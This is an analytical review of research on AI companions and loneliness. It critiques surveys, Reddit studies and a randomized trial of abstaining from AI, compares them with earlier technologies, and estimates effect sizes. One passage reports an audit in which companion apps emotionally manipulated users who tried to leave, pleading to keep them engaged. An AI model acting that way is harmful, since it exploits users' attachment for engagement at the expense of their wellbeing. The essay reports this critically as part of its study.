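Folk and Dunn checked whether breakups, moves and other major events could explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use. People felt less connected after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more. A list of major events would not include slower changes, such as a marriage growing distant or depression developing gradually. So there is reasonable evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, and weaker evidence that using chatbots makes people lonelier.

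### From chatbot use to less time with people

If chatbots make people lonelier over time, the obvious explanation would be that they displace time with other people. Zhang and colleagues tested this by surveying Character.AI users again after a year. They proposed that heavy users keep up their use, which leaves them less time with other people and so lowers their well-being.

The results fit each step. People who were one SD apart in intensity of use at the start were 0.42 SD apart a year later, allowing for other differences. At the second survey, one SD more use went with 0.17 SD less time with people in person, and one SD more time with people went with well-being 0.14 SD higher. The part of the link between use and well-being that runs through contact with people is the product of the last two figures:

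−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024 SD

The abstract says that lower contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. In the model, though, a further 0.06 SD has nothing to do with contact. Contact therefore accounts for only

0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.06) ≈ 29%

of the link. The remaining 0.06 SD was not statistically significant, which is presumably why the researchers set it aside. But failing to reach significance doesn't make an estimate zero.

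Timing is a bigger problem. The researchers asked about time spent with people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Someone who saw fewer people after moving house and then started using a chatbot would fit the displacement theory, even though the chatbot didn't cause the drop in contact.

Only the comparison between use at the start and well-being a year later has a clear order in time. After adjusting for later use, Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between the two, with an estimate of −0.03 SD and a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.06. When they replaced later use with simulated figures for use between the surveys, the link with lower well-being persisted, but it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. We would expect this if only recent chatbot use matters, but also if unhappiness leads people to use chatbots.

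Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of this loss was unrelated to chatbots, because 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website that recruited them. But those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't, so a simple comparison of the two surveys is misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure leaves out many of the happier people. The researchers adjusted their main models for who came back, but they couldn't adjust for differences they didn't measure. They also know least about the heaviest users, who might be at most risk.

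### Replika users' posts on Reddit

Surveys of existing users also miss what people were like before they had a companion. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using old Reddit posts. They found people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Replika forum, and collected everything they had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They then matched 1,984 of these people with similar users of forums about ChatGPT and other chatbots, about voice assistants, or about films and cute animals.

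Software trained on posts from forums such as r/lonely and r/depression estimated how many posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. All three rose among Replika users compared with every other group. The paper reports that expressions of loneliness were 63% to 106% higher, depending on the comparison group, but the estimated change from before to after was only about half a percentage point of a person's posts. For suicidal thoughts, the change was between 0.6 and 1.4 points.

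Even these modest increases are hard to interpret. The "after" year starts with a person's first post in a Replika forum, so the year before contains no posts in those forums. Someone who starts writing about a companion will use more words about friendship, love and being alone, and software that looks for the vocabulary of r/lonely may count this as loneliness. The other groups also took up new subjects, but questions about a voice assistant seldom use such words.

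The software was about 90% accurate in tests, which sounds better than it is when loneliness is rare. Suppose that 2 posts in 100 really express loneliness and the software is right about 90% of posts of each kind. It would correctly flag 1.8 of the 2 lonely posts and wrongly flag 9.8 of the other 98. The share of flagged posts that are really lonely would be

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.8) ≈ 16%

A small change in the kind of posts the software misclassifies could then look like a change in loneliness. Sad language also doesn't always mean that someone is getting worse. Replika users wrote more about grief too, which Yuan and colleagues interpret partly as a sign that people were working through it.

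People can use Replika for months before joining a forum about it, so the date of someone's first post isn't necessarily when they began using the app. They may also join at a low point, and the matching accounts for how they wrote in the previous year but not for an event such as a bereavement the week before. The posts are therefore better evidence that people who join Replika forums are often in distress than that Replika caused the distress.

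The same team interviewed 18 users of AI companions. They were lonely, averaging 6.7 out of 9 on the three-question loneliness scale, compared with 3.9 for the older Americans in Hughes's survey. One woman said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends and that "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put people first, but ended up in bed chatting with the app. A widower whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out used a chatbot to rehearse what to say. These accounts show that AI companions displace some human relationships and help others, but not how often each happens.

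Rehearsing with AI has some experimental support. In a 2026 study that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to go through with the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran the only one of these studies that can show cause and effect. In mid-2026 they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. The one-day break gave the control group the experience of quitting too, as in the later Facebook trial. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts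 for messages sent from other devices.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI compared with 1 day | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 SD higher | Yes |
| Social interactions per day | 0.15 SD higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 SD higher | No |
| Time spent socialising | 0.13 SD higher | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
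| Time spent working | 0.05 SD lower | No |
| Mood and general well-being | No clear change | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | 0.16 SD lower | Yes |

The effect on loneliness is small and imprecise. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The researchers did not correct for testing both loneliness and mood because they had named them in advance as separate predictions. A simple correction would double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result is more convincing because people also reported more contact and more support, as displacement would predict.

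The trial's participants rarely used AI for company. Some 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. So AI may displace human contact even among people who don't treat it as a companion. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking her mother misses the family news she would have heard. In their written answers, about 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks said they had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives, about as many as noticed an improvement.

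Uneven dropout could have biased the results. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, probably because the 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80 and the control group less than $6. The larger payment may have kept in the study a kind of person who left the control group. If so, these people would make up about

1 − (74.3 ÷ 85.9) ≈ 13.5%

of the 14-day group at the end. For them to explain the whole effect on loneliness, their loneliness would have to have fallen by

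0.10 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.74 SD

more than everyone else's. That seems unlikely, although a smaller difference could explain part of the effect. The researchers got similar results when they gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts.

The participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel closer to people, or may think the researchers want to hear that. But a general wish to report good news should also have raised participants' mood ratings, which didn't improve. Expectations specifically about social life are harder to rule out, because the researchers relied on people's own reports of their contact with others.

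The reduction in loneliness didn't depend on how much time people had spent on AI each day. This counts against a simple theory of displacement, in which the heaviest users should gain the most time for other people by stopping. The reduction did depend on the age of people's ChatGPT accounts. In Zhao and colleagues' model, it was almost zero for people whose accounts were one SD newer than average, and about 0.2 SD for those whose accounts were one SD older. They suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If they are right, trials that introduce people to a chatbot for a month will miss much of the effect. But they tested two possible influences and found evidence for only one, so another trial should confirm the result before forecasters rely on it.

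Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group. They said they were using AI less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. If their use had largely returned to normal, continued abstinence can't explain the lasting effect. Perhaps they had got back into the habit of seeing people. However, only 442 of the 625 answered the follow-up, and its estimate has a margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.30 SD, so the apparent growth of the effect from 0.10 to 0.16 SD could easily be chance.

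The trial provides better evidence of displacement than any of the studies of companion users, but it doesn't directly measure the effects of AI companions. A Replika user who gave up the app might see more people, as these participants did, or might just lose a source of comfort. To find out, researchers would need to run the same trial with people who use AI for company. They might be harder to recruit, since the most attached users may refuse to give it up for $40 a week.

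### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies have occasionally taken companions away from users without their consent. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and previously affectionate companions began rejecting users' advances. Yuan and colleagues note that the change caused widespread distress. In *Lessons from an app update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the old one. Replika later restored the feature for existing users.

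The same thing happened with a general-purpose assistant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that some people had come to regard as a friend or partner. After protests, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further objections. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, but that was hundreds of thousands of people, and most other users no longer had the option.

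These reactions show that some people become deeply attached to AI companions, including ones not designed for that purpose. They are a poor guide to the typical user, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post about it. When Zhang and colleagues first surveyed Character.AI users, the average answer was 5 out of 7 on whether they would be sorry to lose their chatbots, but 3.5, slightly below the midpoint, on whether they felt out of touch after time away from them. A year later, a quarter of those who took the follow-up survey had stopped using chatbots, and people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to have continued.

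Grief over losing an AI companion also doesn't show that it had replaced human relationships, since people mourn pets while keeping their friends. Researchers could use a sudden withdrawal to help test for displacement by recording how much time users spent with other people before and after it, but they would have to start recording before the company announced the change.

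## What the cases share, and where AI companions differ

Studies of AI companions cover at most about a year of use, so anyone forecasting the next ten or twenty years has to rely partly on evidence from earlier technologies. The table compares the main prediction about each technology with what happened.

| Technology | Main prediction | Courtship | Friendship | Loneliness | Why the prediction held or missed |
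|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Calls would replace visits | Hardly any evidence | Visiting survived and may have increased | No measurements | Missed: people used calls to arrange meetings with those they already knew |
| Television | Viewing would displace group life | No evidence | Fewer group meetings; effect on close friends unknown | Brief relief; weak evidence of anything longer | Held in part: more channels meant fewer meetings and less trust |
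| Early artificial companions | Love with robots would be normal by about 2050 | Some people have chatbot partners, but none can legally marry them | Little evidence | Some relief in small trials with older people | Undecided: feelings have changed faster than the law |
| Home internet | Heavy use would leave people lonely and isolated | No evidence apart from online dating | Heavier users' circles shrank at first, with no overall effect later | Rose slightly with use at first, then stopped rising | Mostly missed: friends came online, services improved, and chance had probably exaggerated the early harm |
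| Online dating | Endless choice would make couples unstable | Friends lost their role as go-betweens; couples stayed about as stable | Probably fewer introductions; effect on friendship itself unknown | Tiny fall among the students most exposed to Tinder | Missed: people with more choice still settled down |
| Social platforms and smartphones | People would be always connected and lonelier | No evidence apart from dating apps | Much less time together, for disputed reasons | No clear long-term rise among adults; dispute over teenagers | Half right: time together fell, but adults did not become clearly lonelier |

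The record doesn't support the common view that every such fear was a false alarm, and it has large gaps. Online dating is the only case with good evidence on courtship, and researchers tracked both friendship and loneliness for more than a decade only for social platforms and smartphones.

### How the forecasts went wrong

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that Americans' predictions in those years about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. John Carty of AT&T correctly predicted wireless telephones but wrongly predicted world brotherhood. Part of the difference in accuracy may be due to scoring, because it is easier to agree on whether a telephone has a wire than on whether it has brought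 people together.

Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific field made no difference. This is a reason to be cautious about Pool's finding that the best forecasts of the telephone came from engineers who understood the market. Predictions that things would stay the same were also no more accurate than predictions of change. A forecast that AI companions will have little effect therefore needs as much evidence as any other, even though it may sound cautious.

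Telephone companies expected business messages and underestimated how much people would use the phone to gossip. Forecasters could make the opposite mistake with ChatGPT and overestimate how much people confide in a product sold for tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But someone might send fifty messages about a spreadsheet and one about leaving her husband, so the share of messages on a topic can understate its importance to the user.

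The HomeNet headlines treated a finding from people's first year or two online as a permanent feature of the internet. Research on AI companions could be misread the same way. *Only time will tell*, from the German research centre RC Trust, describes a review in which most papers were presented as longitudinal, but few tracked how people's behaviour or well-being changed during the study. One survey before and one after can show that people became lonelier, but not whether the change all happened in the first week. Early results can also be too reassuring if harm builds up slowly, as the result for older ChatGPT accounts in Zhao's trial hints it may.

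Adoption figures have misled forecasters in both directions. Online dating seemed to have leveled off in the late 2000s, just before smartphones spread it further. A forecast in 1920 that farm telephones would keep spreading would have been wrong for the next thirty years. A surge or slump in companion app downloads is therefore weak evidence about how many people will use the apps in 2040.

The alarm over missing confidants came from relying on a single survey, although other answers in that survey contradicted the result. Campaigners now often cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families on media, in which 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had used an AI companion. That figure includes anyone who had tried one once. According to De Freitas, 13% of the teenagers used one daily and 12% used one for emotional or mental health support.

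Finally, forecasters tended to predict averages when much of the change was in who gained and who lost. The home internet helped extraverts more than introverts, and Facebook's arrival did most harm to students who already had reason to feel left out. Such differences can cancel out. Suppose that an AI companion made 80% of its users less lonely by 0.05 SD and the other 20% lonelier by 0.2 SD. The average change would be

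0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0

and a trial that reported only the average would find no effect, however many people took part.

### The case that this is another panic

Amy Orben, one of the sceptics in the dispute over teenagers and phones, made the best-known version of the argument for continuity in 2020, when she described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". The Philosophical Salon explains that society goes through much the same fears with each new technology, just as Sisyphus had to keep rolling a boulder up a hill for ever because it always rolled back down.

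In an interview with the online magazine Future, Orben described how research gets drawn in. Politicians want answers at once, so researchers design studies they can finish quickly. The media report the results, and politicians act on them before anyone knows very much. By the time good evidence exists, people may be worrying about a newer technology. In a passage quoted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, she warns that psychology, her own field, could become "an accomplice to a never-ending Sisyphean cycle".

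People's alarm about a technology also depends on whether they are used to it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. A father who watched television every day as a boy may think television is harmless and Character.AI is dangerous, without having looked at evidence on either.

People have often adapted, too. Emily Post came to accept dinner invitations by telephone, and the rabbi's daughter in HomeNet got bored with chat rooms.

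This argument explains why people worry, but a predictable worry can still be correct. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* itself allows that a truly dangerous innovation could come along. Critics feared that television would keep people away from their clubs and associations, and in Java it did. Adaptation can also hide a loss. Few people under 30 miss the days when friends and relatives introduced couples, because they never lived through them.

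Orben's account is a poor reason for doing nothing. She told Future that researchers should try to guess what people will panic about in five or ten years and start collecting data before the panic begins.

### The case that AI companions are different

An AI companion takes the other person's place, as television does, but unlike television it replies to what the user has just said and can remember what they said last month. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) compared chatbots with what more than 50 years of research has found about close relationships. They accept that people and chatbots can influence each other and talk often, about many things, over a long time.

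An AI companion also never needs a favor in return, and someone who gets used to that might find friends more tiring, as Turkle feared. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that these relationships have no natural end. Friends move away or die, but a chatbot can carry on until its maker shuts it down. The paper describes the harms that might follow from such traits as speculative.

Many companion apps make more money the longer people stay. De Freitas cites an audit in which five major apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One character pleaded, "I exist solely for you, remember?", and another grabbed the user's wrist. These tactics significantly increased how much people kept engaging with the app. So although an AI companion has no needs, its maker may have it act as if it does.

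De Freitas lists seven features that should strengthen people's bonds, such as being available on demand, seeming to have feelings and not judging. AI companions have all seven, at least in part, while pets and people have five each. The list helps explain why AI companions are appealing, but the choice of features favours them. A human friend can also give hugs, lend money and introduce someone to her brother. If those three were added, people would have eight of the ten features and AI companions would still have seven.

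Those who expect continuity can reply that a new kind of machine can still have familiar effects. After Guingrich and Graziano's trial, far more people kept playing word games than kept using Replika. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports both sides, since warmer chatbots lost much of their extra appeal within a month but still left people more eager to seek AI companionship.

Scholars who expected online dating to follow the telephone's pattern were wrong because they overlooked the effect of a searchable list of single people. A machine that can hold a conversation is at least as new as that list, so the telephone's record offers little reassurance about AI companions. Critics who expected online dating to produce unstable couples were also wrong, since it changed how people met far more than how long they stayed together. AI companions could likewise take over some of what friends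 do without making friendship much rarer. The comparison is limited, though, because Replika's users stay with the app instead of moving on to another person, as Tinder's do.

Others also use the past as a guide but think social media is the relevant precedent. *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, published in After Babel, the newsletter Jonathan Haidt founded, calls chatbots and companions the next uncontrolled mass experiment on children. *AI companions*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, argues that AI companions carry many of the same risks as social media in a more personal and potent form, and that regulators acted on social media only after the harm was widespread.

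The analogy is convincing about companies' incentives and the slowness of regulators, but less so about the harm itself. Facebook probably did its damage by leading users to compare themselves with their peers, and AI companions mostly lack that comparison. If they do more harm, they will probably do it in another way.

### Attachment is not the same as displacement

Some researchers think AI companions are different because users become attached to them. In psychology, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and is distressed by separation. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs, and calls the apps "hyper attachment" objects because they provoke these responses unusually strongly. Replika users, for example, expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing a favourite app,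 game character or car, though less than losing a pet. De Freitas concedes that the evidence on confidence to explore is the most tentative.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more sceptical review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues concluded that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies don't show attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Using a chatbot for reassurance isn't an addiction unless, for example, people lose control of the habit or carry on despite real harm.

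That verdict rests on only twelve studies, two of which had not been peer reviewed. The team had lost the records of their original search, so they rechecked each source, and they don't claim to have found every relevant study. Their review leaves attachment unproven but doesn't show that it is absent.

Much of the disagreement is about how much evidence to require. De Freitas gathers the four signs from different studies, including interviews with 14 Replika users for one sign and Reddit posts for another, which shows that each sign occurs in some users. Researchers described in *Human-AI attachment* apply a stricter standard, under which the same person must seek out the AI when upset, be distressed without it and get consistent comfort from it. Some Replika users probably meet that standard, but nobody yet knows what share do.

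Forecasting effects on friendship doesn't require an answer, because people can be attached to something, such as a pet, without giving up their friends. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation between attachment and harm. The researchers extracted 8,207 accounts of dealings with an AI companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities and sorted the companions by role. Romantic partners were associated with strong attachment (15%), but disruption to people's lives, including their relationships, was more common with companions that acted as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted what people chose to post, and someone whose life is already in disarray has more reason to want a coach. Still, the figures suggest that forecasters shouldn't use attachment as a measure of displacement.

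A better measure may already exist. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-question scale, developed with 1,259 people, that scores emotional closeness to an AI separately from using it in place of human contact. De Freitas offers a prediction that researchers could test with this scale. If apps divert people's wish to look after someone, then users who feel responsible for their companion, such as those who feel guilty about closing the app, should withdraw more from other people, regardless of how much comfort the companion gives them.

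### Whether the lonely will lose most

In a September 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that AI companions could widen the gap between people with many relationships and people with few, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). They expect people with family and friends to use a companion to supplement those relationships, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation, and isolated people to use one as a substitute. With less practice at dealing with others, isolated people may lose social skills, which would make human company even harder to find.

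The paper's framework draws on existing studies, which support some of its steps better than others. In a survey of Character.AI users, those with fewer close friends and relatives were indeed somewhat more likely to use it for companionship. But the link between heavier use and higher well-being was strongest among people with small networks, the opposite of a rich-get-richer pattern.

Isolated people also have less human contact to displace. SmarterArticles cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, and interprets their use as substitution because the chatbot filled a role that no human in their lives was filling. If so, it didn't replace anyone. Using it might have kept the students from making friends, but a single survey can't show whether it did.

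Judging from earlier technologies, it is reasonable to expect AI companions to affect people unequally, but it is much less certain that people with few friends will lose most. In Java, richer people cut back most on meetings when more channels arrived. Tinder made sexual activity more unequal, but the least active students didn't lose out. HomeNet's extraverts probably gained because the internet helped them see more of friends they already had, whereas an AI companion "is not a doorway to other people", as SmarterArticles puts it.

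### The best precedent for each outcome

Online dating is the best guide to how AI might affect courtship, partly because no other case has good evidence. It suggests that AI could quickly take over some of what friends do for people looking for a partner, such as helping them decide what to write to a match, without making the resulting couples much less stable. No earlier technology, including online dating, is a good guide to what happens when someone chooses an AI partner instead of a human one. The Character.AI survey found no sign that single people were especially drawn to AI companionship, but it is only one survey of one app.

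Television is the best precedent for how AI companions will affect friendship, because it is also a substitute that people can enjoy without leaving home. The telephone and home internet became useful for friendship because they connected people to their friends, so forecasts based on them would be too optimistic. If AI companions affect friendship as television did, people will give up some club meetings and contact with acquaintances before they give up close friends.

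The main reason for doubt is that people can tell an AI companion about a divorce and get advice, which they couldn't do with a television. According to De Freitas, about a third of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had chosen an AI companion over a person to discuss something important or serious. Close friends may therefore tell AI companions some things they would have told each other, even if they see each other as often as before.

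For loneliness, television is a good guide only to the short-term effects of AI companions, since a favourite programme and a chat with a companion both seem to bring temporary relief. Social platforms and smartphones are a better guide to effects over several years, because Americans' time with friends fell sharply without adults becoming clearly lonelier. If AI companions follow that pattern, they could replace much of the time adults spend together while barely changing their average loneliness. The effects on teenagers are harder to forecast because the dispute over their loneliness is unresolved.

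## How large the effects could be

Earlier technologies suggest what kinds of effects to expect from AI companions, but not how large they will be. The size depends on how many people use AI companions, how long they spend on them and what they give up to do so. Surveys now give rough estimates of the number of users. The other two factors are mostly guesswork, but simple arithmetic can still show which claims are plausible and which would require nearly everyone to change how they live.

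### How many people use AI for company

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February whether they ever used chatbots for various purposes, listing companionship separately from emotional support or advice. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) screened about 4,000 online adults in May and counted as a companion user anyone who had recently used AI for at least one of seven purposes, ranging from entertainment to romantic chat. A July 2025 AP-NORC poll asked about companionship without defining it, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025.

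| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US adults | Had ever used AI for companionship | 16% |
| AP-NORC, US adults | Used AI for companionship at least once a day | 6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US adults | Used chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US adults | Used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Rainie and Husser, online US adults | Had used AI for any of the seven purposes | 27% |
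| McClain and colleagues, US teenagers | Had used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |

AP-NORC found that 16% of people had used AI for companionship, while Gottfried and colleagues found 4%. Even AP-NORC's share of daily users was higher than 4%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it is unlikely that three quarters of users gave up within seven months. Differences in the surveys' wording are a better explanation. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day could choose "emotional support or advice" over "companionship" if both are listed, but might well choose "companionship" if no other option fits. The 16% may also include people who tried it once and stopped.

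The 27% figure is high mainly because the definition is broad. Two thirds of the companion users had used AI for entertainment, so asking for a funny poem about a cat could be enough to qualify. Only 20% of them had turned to AI because they were lonely, which as a share of all online adults is

0.27 × 0.20 ≈ 5%

That is close to the 4% in the February survey. When the two surveys ask about roughly the same thing, they roughly agree.

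Wording can change the answers even within one survey. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users to choose among descriptions of AI, 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, and the rest called it a tool or mostly a tool. When asked directly, about a third said they considered it a friend, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which ran the survey.

The best estimate of how many people use AI companions combines the February survey's answers on support and companionship, since both count. This puts use between 10% of American adults, if everyone who wants companionship also wants support, and 14%, if the two groups don't overlap. Use is much more common among young adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives 20% for support and 7% for companionship among people under 30, compared with 2% and 1% among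 those aged 65 and over.

The 12% figure for teenagers matches the one for support in Common Sense Media's survey. Another figure for young people is more likely to cause alarm. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world, and 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). But about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the other 7% had an AI companion, the share of companion users with a strong friendship would be at least

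(33 − 7) ÷ 33 ≈ 79%

So most of these young people have not replaced all their friends with a chatbot, although they might have had more friends without one.

Figures for romance vary even more. Among Rainie and Husser's companion users, 9% had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months, or about 2% of online adults. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 adults, 11% had had a flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot. In a counselling firm's survey, described in The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’*, 28% said they had had an "intimate or romantic relationship" with one. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, because people who have had a romance with a chatbot should also be among those who have flirted with one. The 2% figure is the most useful for forecasting because it covers a fixed recent period. Romance is a minority use even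 on Character.AI. Zhang and colleagues found that 3.6% of people who were still using chatbots after a year described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

### How much people use it

Daily use matters more than occasional use, but the surveys measure it poorly. Of Rainie and Husser's companion users, 36% used chatbots every day, though for any purpose, including work. Of those daily users, 29% had turned to AI when lonely. The share of online adults who fit both descriptions is

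0.27 × 0.36 × 0.29 ≈ 3%

and some of them may have turned to AI for company only once in six months. AP-NORC's 6% for daily companionship therefore looks high, unless many people seek company from AI every day without feeling lonely.

None of these surveys shows how many minutes people spend on AI companions. *Digital Companionship*, the survey of Replika and ChatGPT users, recruited people who spent more than three hours a week on one of them, or about 26 minutes a day. An hour a day is probably well above average. Use is also very uneven. *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (Bates Ramirez, 2025) reports that in research by OpenAI and MIT, the 10% of people who spent the most time on ChatGPT were more than twice as likely to seek emotional support from it as the 10% who spent the least.

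### Loneliness

Suppose that 20% of adults count as lonely, slightly more than the WHO's estimate of 1 in 6, and that loneliness scores follow a bell curve. The best available estimate of the effect is 0.10 SD, which is how much loneliness fell when Zhao and colleagues took AI away from ChatGPT users. Applying this figure to AI companions is an assumption, because the trial removed general-purpose assistants from people who mostly used them for tasks. It is also an assumption that taking up AI raises loneliness by as much as giving it up lowers it.

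If users' scores rose by 0.10 SD, the share of users who are lonely would go from 20% to 22.9%. If 30% of adults were users, the share of all adults who are lonely would be

0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 22.9% ≈ 20.9%

If every adult's loneliness score rose by 0.10 SD, the share of adults who are lonely would be 22.9%. The trial's margin of error runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so if 30% of adults used AI companions, the share could be from 20.1% to 21.7%. If companions instead reduced those users' loneliness by 0.10 SD, the share would fall to 19.2%. A change of one percentage point either way would be hard to detect even in a survey as large as the one by Gottfried and colleagues, which has a margin of error of 1.6 points.

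A forecast that 30% of adults will be lonely needs a much larger effect. Everyone's score would have to rise by 0.32 SD, or a third of adults' scores by 0.84 SD. In the second case, half of the people affected would be lonely:

2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 50% = 30%

An effect of 0.84 SD is more than eight times the average harm that the main deactivation experiments found for Facebook or ChatGPT. Anyone who expects AI companions to cause a loneliness epidemic on that scale should explain why companions would be so much more harmful than those products.

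A small rise in the total could still include serious harm to a few people. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 11% of companion users, or about 3% of online adults, would rather talk with AI than with friends or family. If 3% of adults became lonelier by a full SD and nobody else changed, the total would rise to 21.1%. It would be almost the same if 30% of adults became lonelier by 0.10 SD, but a change of a full SD would be obvious to the person and probably to their family.

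### Time with friends

The average loss of contact with other people can be written as

share of adults who use AI companions × minutes of use a day × minutes of contact displaced per minute of use

If 10% of adults use one for 60 minutes a day, and each minute displaces 0.3 minutes with other people, the loss is

0.10 × 60 × 0.3 = 1.8 minutes a day

The 10% is in line with the surveys, but the other two figures are assumptions. Two comparisons suggest that 0.3 is on the high side. Americans spent about 34 minutes a day with friends in 2019, out of roughly 16 waking hours. If people made room for a chatbot by cutting everything they do in equal proportion, each minute of use would displace only

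34 ÷ 960 ≈ 0.04 minutes with friends

AI companions probably displace more than that, because people tend to use them in free time when they might otherwise see someone. Television and radio offer a second comparison. In Java, about a tenth of the extra time people spent on them came out of group meetings. Time taken from visits to friends and neighbours would raise that share, but it is not clear by how much.

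A loss of 1.8 minutes is small compared with what has already happened. Time with friends fell by 26 minutes a day between 2003 and 2019, so AI companions would add about 7% to that fall. To repeat the whole fall at the same rate of displacement, every adult would have to spend

26 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 87 minutes a day

with an AI companion. This is possible for some people, but hardly for everyone.

Users themselves, however, would lose 18 minutes a day with other people, more than half the time the average American spends with friends. Some of those minutes would come from time with family or colleagues instead. Even so, a man who used to see a friend for two hours every Sunday could lose the whole visit without noticeably changing the national average.

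Most chatbot users don't report such losses. In the February survey, 13% of users said chatbots helped their relationships with other people, 15% said chatbots hurt those relationships, and 72% said neither. These answers fit a small average effect, with some people gaining and others losing. But they are weak evidence, because people can't easily tell what they would have done without a chatbot. Kraut made the same point about the home internet.

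Losing time with other people may also affect loneliness less than losing enjoyable contact with them. Zhao and colleagues explored why loneliness fell among people who gave up AI. They linked a fall in loneliness of about 0.03 SD to more time spent socialising, and one of about 0.05 SD to greater satisfaction with social contact. They estimated the two separately, so the figures may overlap and shouldn't be added. The difference between them is also uncertain.

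### Finding a partner

The effect on courtship depends mainly on what share of single people have an AI partner and how much less likely this makes them to find a human one. Suppose that 10% of singles have an AI partner and that they form 30% fewer couples as a result. The 10% is an assumption, about five times the share of online adults who have recently used AI for romantic chat, and the 30% is a guess.

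With these figures, out of 1,000 single people who would have formed 500 couples, 30 (10% × 30%) stay with a chatbot instead. The effect on the total number of couples depends on whether their 30 would-be partners find someone else. If those partners pair off with each other, there are 15 fewer couples, a fall of 3%. If they all stay single, there are 30 fewer, a fall of 6%.

The fall would be nearer 6% if most of the people who withdrew were men, since the women they would have met mostly couldn't pair off with each other. Surveys suggest that most of them likely would be men. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 11% of male companion users and 6% of female ones had used AI for romantic chat. But those women might meet men who would otherwise have stayed single, and then the number of couples might not fall at all.

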